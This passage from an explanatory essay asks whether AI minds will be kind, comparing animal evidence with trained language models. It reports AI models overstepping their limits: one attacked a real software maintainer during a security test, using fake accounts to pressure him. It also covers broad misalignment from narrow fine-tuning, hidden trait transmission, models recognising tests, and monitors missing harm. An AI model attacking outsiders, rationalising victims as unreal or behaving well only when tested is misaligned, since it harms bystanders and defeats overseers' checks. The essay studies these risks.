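| Marmosets and tamarins | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Elephants | Yes | Perhaps | Mildly | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Killer whales | Yes | Perhaps | Little evidence | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Crows and their relatives | Some species | Perhaps | Some species | Perhaps | Yes | No |
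| Ants | Usually | No | Yes, often lethally | No | Yes | No |
| Octopuses | No | No | No | Unknown | Yes | No |

All of these animals evolved with limited intelligence, so comparing them can't show what would happen without that limit. No other animal has a culture that teaches concern for all outsiders. If limited intelligence or such a culture is essential for human kindness, we couldn't learn that from the animal evidence.

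Chimpanzees and bonobos have nearly the same entries but treat strangers very differently, so either the list leaves out something important or small differences in degree matter a great deal. For example, bonobo females form strong alliances that restrain males, and some researchers think more reliable food reduced competition among bonobos. Soares could take the contrast as support for his view that kindness depends on details. Christiano could reply that one of only two species in the genus is fairly tolerant of outsiders, which would be surprising if such tolerance needed an astronomically unlikely series of accidents.

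### Where animals widen the sample and where they repeat it

Other social animals are most useful as new cases when they live differently from humans and evolved social life separately. Dolphins have no hands or homes, yet they cooperate across groups. Marmosets help readily despite their small brains, so helpfulness doesn't require human intelligence. Ants form enormous societies without anything resembling kindness, which weakens the argument that every successful society must develop it. Another monkey from a family that researchers have already studied adds much less.

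All these species are still products of natural selection acting on genes. Mammals and birds also depend on adults early in life, and many need companions throughout their lives. These conditions are plausible sources of affection, so a sample made up mostly of such animals may overestimate how often minds become kind without those conditions. Adding more such species wouldn't remove this bias.

The animals in these studies are also roughly equal in power. A chimpanzee usually needs several allies to kill an adult rival safely, and it may later be outnumbered itself. No animal has ever been powerful enough to ignore every other member of its species for life. The closest cases are brief imbalances of power, which in chimpanzees and many other mammals often end in the death of the weaker party.

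## Testing whether trained AI systems add new cases

Natural selection produced every animal that biologists can compare with humans. Trained AI systems are the only minds, or mind-like systems, known to come from a different optimizer. Researchers can measure what a language model does, even though people dispute whether it wants anything. They can also train another model under changed conditions, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of an intelligent species.

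### Evolution and training compared

| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | Genomes, which build brains that then learn | The network's parameters |
| Signal | How many offspring survive | The loss on each piece of text, then scores from raters, tests and users |
| Surroundings | A physical world with relatives, rivals and predators | Human writing, then exercises and conversations |
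| When it stops | Only when the lineage dies out | When developers decide to stop |

The first row is Pope's point that evolution shapes a learning process, while training shapes the learned system directly. A genome has little room for exceptions, which may be why human concern extends to creatures that can't reciprocate. Training can adjust all of a large language model's billions of parameters at every step, so the model can learn a narrower rule, such as "be considerate when a rater will read the answer", if that rule scores better. But a developer can also reward considerate behaviour for its own sake, whereas natural selection could favour it only for its effect on offspring.

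Natural selection works from a much less detailed signal than language model training does. A whole human life adds little more than a count of surviving relatives, and chance affects that count so much that selection can't remove a very slight kindness. Training corrects a language model on each word or part of a word, in texts that can total trillions of words. Training has random noise too, but it may remove smaller inefficiencies than natural selection could. That weakens one of Christiano's reasons for expecting slight kindness to persist, though only where kindness lowers the training score.

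In *The space of minds*, Karpathy compares the pressures that shape animal minds with those that shape language models. Animals must keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world, and natural selection gave them strong drives for power, status and reproduction. Social animals also use a lot of brainpower on bonds, alliances and working out what others think. A language model gets most of its signal from imitating human text. Developers then reward it for solving problems, which Karpathy thinks gives it an urge to guess what the task is and collect the reward. They also test which versions keep the most people coming back, which teaches the model to please the average user. He concludes that commerce has shaped language models much more than biological evolution has.

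If Karpathy is right, AI systems were not shaped by the pressures that led chimpanzees to kill their neighbours, or by those that led animals to care about their companions. A mind shaped by neither might be indifferent to people, which would be dangerous if people were in its way. Karpathy adds that the contrast with animals is muddled, because language models learn from things humans made.

### Copying from human text

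Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so a model that behaves considerately may be reproducing human kindness instead of providing a second, independent case of kindness arising. Similarly, agreement between two witnesses is weaker evidence if one of them read the other's statement first.

Suppose that imperfect optimization either tends to make minds kind or doesn't. A capable mind that had never encountered anything human might have a 60 percent chance of behaving kindly in the first case and a 10 percent chance in the second. Kind behaviour from that mind would favour the first hypothesis by 6 to 1. A model that had learned from human text and then been rewarded for considerate answers might have a 95 percent chance of behaving kindly in the first case and a 90 percent chance in the second, so its kindness would favour the first hypothesis by only about 1.06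 to 1.

Copying is much less of a problem for predicting the next few AI systems. Developers will probably train them on much the same text, so today's models are a sample from nearly the right population. Inferring from one language model to another also doesn't depend on how closely training resembles natural selection. Copying is itself a cause of kindness, one that no evolved species could rely on at the start.

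How much this helps depends on what the models copy and for how long. Human writing depicts cruel and dishonest people as well as caring ones. Later training may also reward a model for finishing a task even if a considerate person would have done it differently.

Adding more models provides little new evidence. Suppose twenty chat models from different companies have a pairwise correlation of 0.9 because they share most of their text and training methods. By the formula for effective sample size, they count as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent models.

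### Agents that learned without human data

Some AI systems have never learned from human behaviour. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. It has never harmed anyone, but it can't represent anything beyond the board, so, like a calculator, it doesn't count as an example of a harmless mind.

Agents that share a world are slightly more informative. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a video game. Each agent could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game, but got no direct reward for firing. Agents trained where apples were plentiful mostly left each other alone, while those trained where apples were scarce fired much more often. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in this game but cooperated more in another that rewarded hunting together.

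Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller evolved simulated robots that could keep the food they found or share it with their group. Sharing spread when the robots were related closely enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule, as it does in animals. This supports the view that kin selection depends on relatedness rather than on anything specific to biological bodies. However, the researchers had copied the selection process from biology.

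None of these agents understood that another agent wanted something. Researchers also chose the rewards and the environment, and could have made the agents peaceful or aggressive by changing the number of apples. A generally intelligent system that had learned nothing from humans would be a far better test, but the most capable systems are all first trained on human text.

### Carlsmith on how alien AI motives are

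Yudkowsky and Soares expect current methods to give AI systems a messy mix of strange drives that happened to lead to high scores in training. Carlsmith questions this in his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, though he isn't sure they are wrong. He wrote it shortly before joining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He argues that pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes its motives more likely to end up using them.

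Carlsmith also notes that fairly basic training has produced assistants that usually act well, even in situations somewhat unlike those they trained on. He finds this hard to reconcile with their having very alien minds. Researchers who study the inside of networks often find representations that people can understand, though he warns of serious selection effects in that evidence. People are more likely to notice and publish what they can understand.

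He complains that people who worry about AI often learn only from the failures. Many took the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened some users in 2023, as evidence that it is hard to make AI systems behave. They should also count the absence of more such episodes as evidence that it is easy. Suppose a new model has a 50 percent chance of a bad episode if the problem is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. One episode favours "hard" by 5 to 1, and each model without one favours "easy" by 1.8 to 1. If the models were independent, three without an episode would slightly outweigh one with an episode, but models that share training text and methods would be weaker evidence.

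Carlsmith found that when AI systems had misbehaved, they had mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful, playing a character or staying in operation. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal, though he warned that this could change fast. He still thought it quite plausible that AI systems' motives would look alien if people really understood them.

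Carlsmith thinks alien motives needn't be deadly. An honest person will refuse to tell a lie now even if refusing leads them to tell five lies later, because they object to the act itself and aren't trying to minimize the number of lies. An AI could refuse to seize power in the same way, whatever future it would most like to see. Carlsmith observes that humans don't perfectly share each other's values, and resist being killed or brainwashed, yet aren't currently trying to kill everyone. Some of that restraint may come from refusing to do certain things rather than from kindness. If so, humans are evidence that a mind can be harmless with very little warmth towards the weak.

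Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Christiano used the same reasoning to argue that such a mind probably has at least one preference that is kind. Carlsmith replies that an insatiable preference gives a mind only some reason to take over the world. The fear of failing and an aversion to the act could outweigh that reason, unless taking over had almost no downside. This doesn't reassure him much about AIs smarter than humans, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them to refuse power.

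### The effects of narrow bad training

A small amount of extra training can undo much of the good behaviour that Carlsmith counts as evidence. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as they expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming 20 percent of the time. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and others recommended violence. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. The share was about 50 percent for the more capable GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

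Betley and colleagues tested whether the flawed code itself was the cause by training another model on the same code, but with requests that explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. That model didn't become broadly hostile, and neither did one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that the intention implied by the examples matters, because giving people insecure code they asked for is helpful, while giving it to them without telling them is a betrayal.

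A model trained to write insecure code sometimes praised the Nazis. This is easier to explain if models copy human characters than if they have wholly alien drives, because in human writing, someone who secretly sabotages a client's work is often bad in other ways too. Nothing else about insecure code would lead a model to praise the Nazis. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained beforehand, so it doesn't depend on later training in good behaviour.

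The experiment makes it harder to say what counts as one mind in the sample. If 6,000 examples can turn a considerate assistant into one that recommends murder, the network is better described as able to produce many characters than as a kind or unkind mind. People also behave very differently in different circumstances, but few change this much after briefly learning to write bad code. On the other hand, the model only wrote that AIs should rule and did not try to gain power.

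Models can also pass such tendencies to each other. In an experiment described in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code, which made it misaligned. They then had this model write sequences of numbers, and removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Developers often use one model's output to train the next, so a shared tendency may have spread from a single source without anyone noticing.

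### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The most serious evidence about how models treat strangers comes from an accident during a security test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. AISI reports that nobody came to harm.

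Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as part of the simulation, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode without internet access. They added up to 16 statements to the summary of the model's earlier work, each of which said or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an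 attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 trials.

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often bad. It took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was artificial, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusions help them finish a task, but they don't have enough information about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

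They then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios, running each scenario several times, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
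| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Neither model attacked, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, so its record is not evidence of goodwill. Even for Opus 5.5, the result doesn't rule out a low attack rate. A model that attacked in 1 percent of cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no attacks in 300 independent runs.

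Nothing in these results suggests that any model wanted people dead. Järviniemi and colleagues think the models were probably trying to complete the task, which fits Carlsmith's observation that AI systems misbehave for recognisable reasons. The results are also compatible with the slight kindness Christiano has in mind, since it wouldn't stop a mind from harming a stranger to finish something it cared about much more.

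These results do more to weaken the evidence from polite conversation. Five other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people, although for some of them this gap between words and actions nearly vanished when the researchers asked a slightly different question. What a model says about harming people is therefore a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a long task. Humans have a similar gap. For example, many people who say that animals matter buy meat from factory farms.

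Other investigations found less to worry about. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases like the one at AISI. The search found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and no others as severe.

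The rate of 4 in 481 million understates how often an opportunity to attack someone led to an attack, because most of the transcripts probably contained no such opportunity. The first stage of the search looked only for signs of internet access, and it kept just 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Many of those probably offered no reason to break into anything. The rate of 9 in 43 at AISI has the opposite problem, because the test asked the model to break into computers and left its safeguards off.

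### Discarded models and recognised tests

Developers test models before release and retrain or discard those that behave badly. The public therefore mostly sees models that passed these tests. This is a case of survivorship bias in which the developers both made the models and chose which ones to keep.

Suppose 100 training runs produce 50 harmless models and 50 harmful ones, and tests catch 90 percent of the harmful ones. Developers release the 50 harmless models and the 5 harmful ones the tests missed, so 91 percent of released models are harmless. That figure is accurate for released models as long as developers keep testing equally well, but it greatly overstates the share of harmless models that training produces, which is 50 percent.

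The problem gets worse if some models recognise tests. Suppose 20 of the 50 harmful models do, and behave well whenever they think someone is testing them. The tests catch 27 of the other 30. Developers then release 73 models, of which 50, or 68 percent, are harmless. But if an outside group repeats the tests, about 70 of the 73 will pass, and the group will report that 96 percent are harmless. Of the 23 harmful models released, 20 will be ones that recognise tests, because the first round of tests removed most of the others.

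This concern applies to AISI's results. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, considered this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall in the attack rate from 60 percent to almost nothing is real improvement. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate may instead be too high, because it stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated and might have attacked less often if it had believed that real people were involved.

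Retraining a model to penalize bad behaviour in tests might remove the tendency behind that behaviour, or might only teach the model to tell tests from real work. But the way developers filter models is easier to study than the filter that operated on intelligent species, because developers could keep the models they reject and publish how those behaved, while nobody can examine civilizations that destroyed themselves.

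### Domestication or competition

Developers also exert selection when they choose which models to keep, and people disagree about where this will lead. Hendrycks expects it to favour selfishness. An AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that follows "never break the law", so it will usually earn more for its owner, and other companies will copy it. He also thinks the conditions that made altruism advantageous among animals, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, won't exist between humans and AIs that far surpass them.

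*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, replies that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning covers any process with variation, inheritance and unequal success, including dog breeding. But only blind selection, in which nobody chooses, regularly produces selfish creatures. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from reproducing. Humans still decide which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry and Friederich regard present AI systems as domesticated. They also note that engineers borrow ideas from rival companies and redesign systems from scratch, which makes AI development even less like the slow branching of species.

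Domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and that an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders can also produce traits they never intended just by keeping their best animals, which Darwin called unconscious selection. Developers who keep the models that finish the most tasks may likewise be selecting for the motivated reasoning that Järviniemi and colleagues found, and those who keep the models users like best may be selecting for flattery.

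A selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it could also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would have to be selfish already, so pretence can't explain how selection made it selfish. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose argument is about gradual selection. But it doesn't address the danger from models that become selfish for other reasons, as they might through a bad batch of training data.

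A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that in each generation, rule-breaking AIs would gain 5 percent more copies than law-abiding ones if nobody interfered. Starting from 1 percent of the population, they would reach half after about 94 generations. Now suppose that people detect and remove a fraction d of the rule-breakers in every generation. If s is the advantage of breaking rules, rule-breakers become less common when

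(1 + s)(1 − d) < 1

If rule-breaking AIs have a reproductive advantage, s, of 5 percent, people need to remove slightly less than 1 in 20 of them per generation to keep their share from growing. If people remove 1 in 10, the ratio of rule-breakers to law-abiding AIs halves about every 12 generations. Boudry and Friederich's view is plausible when detection is good and rule-breaking gives only a small advantage. Hendrycks's view is plausible when the advantage is large, or when owners who profit from rule-breaking don't want to look for it.

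Harmful behaviour may be harder to detect when a model has persuaded itself that its victim isn't real, because many monitoring systems read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent and there may be none. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident.

Boudry and Friederich describe AI systems that copy themselves without supervision as having "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and choose their own mates. Like Hendrycks, they would expect such systems to become selfish if they competed blindly for computing power and money, though they think intelligent AIs might instead plan their own development. Today's models would be poor evidence about their feral descendants, because nobody would be removing the descendants that behaved badly.
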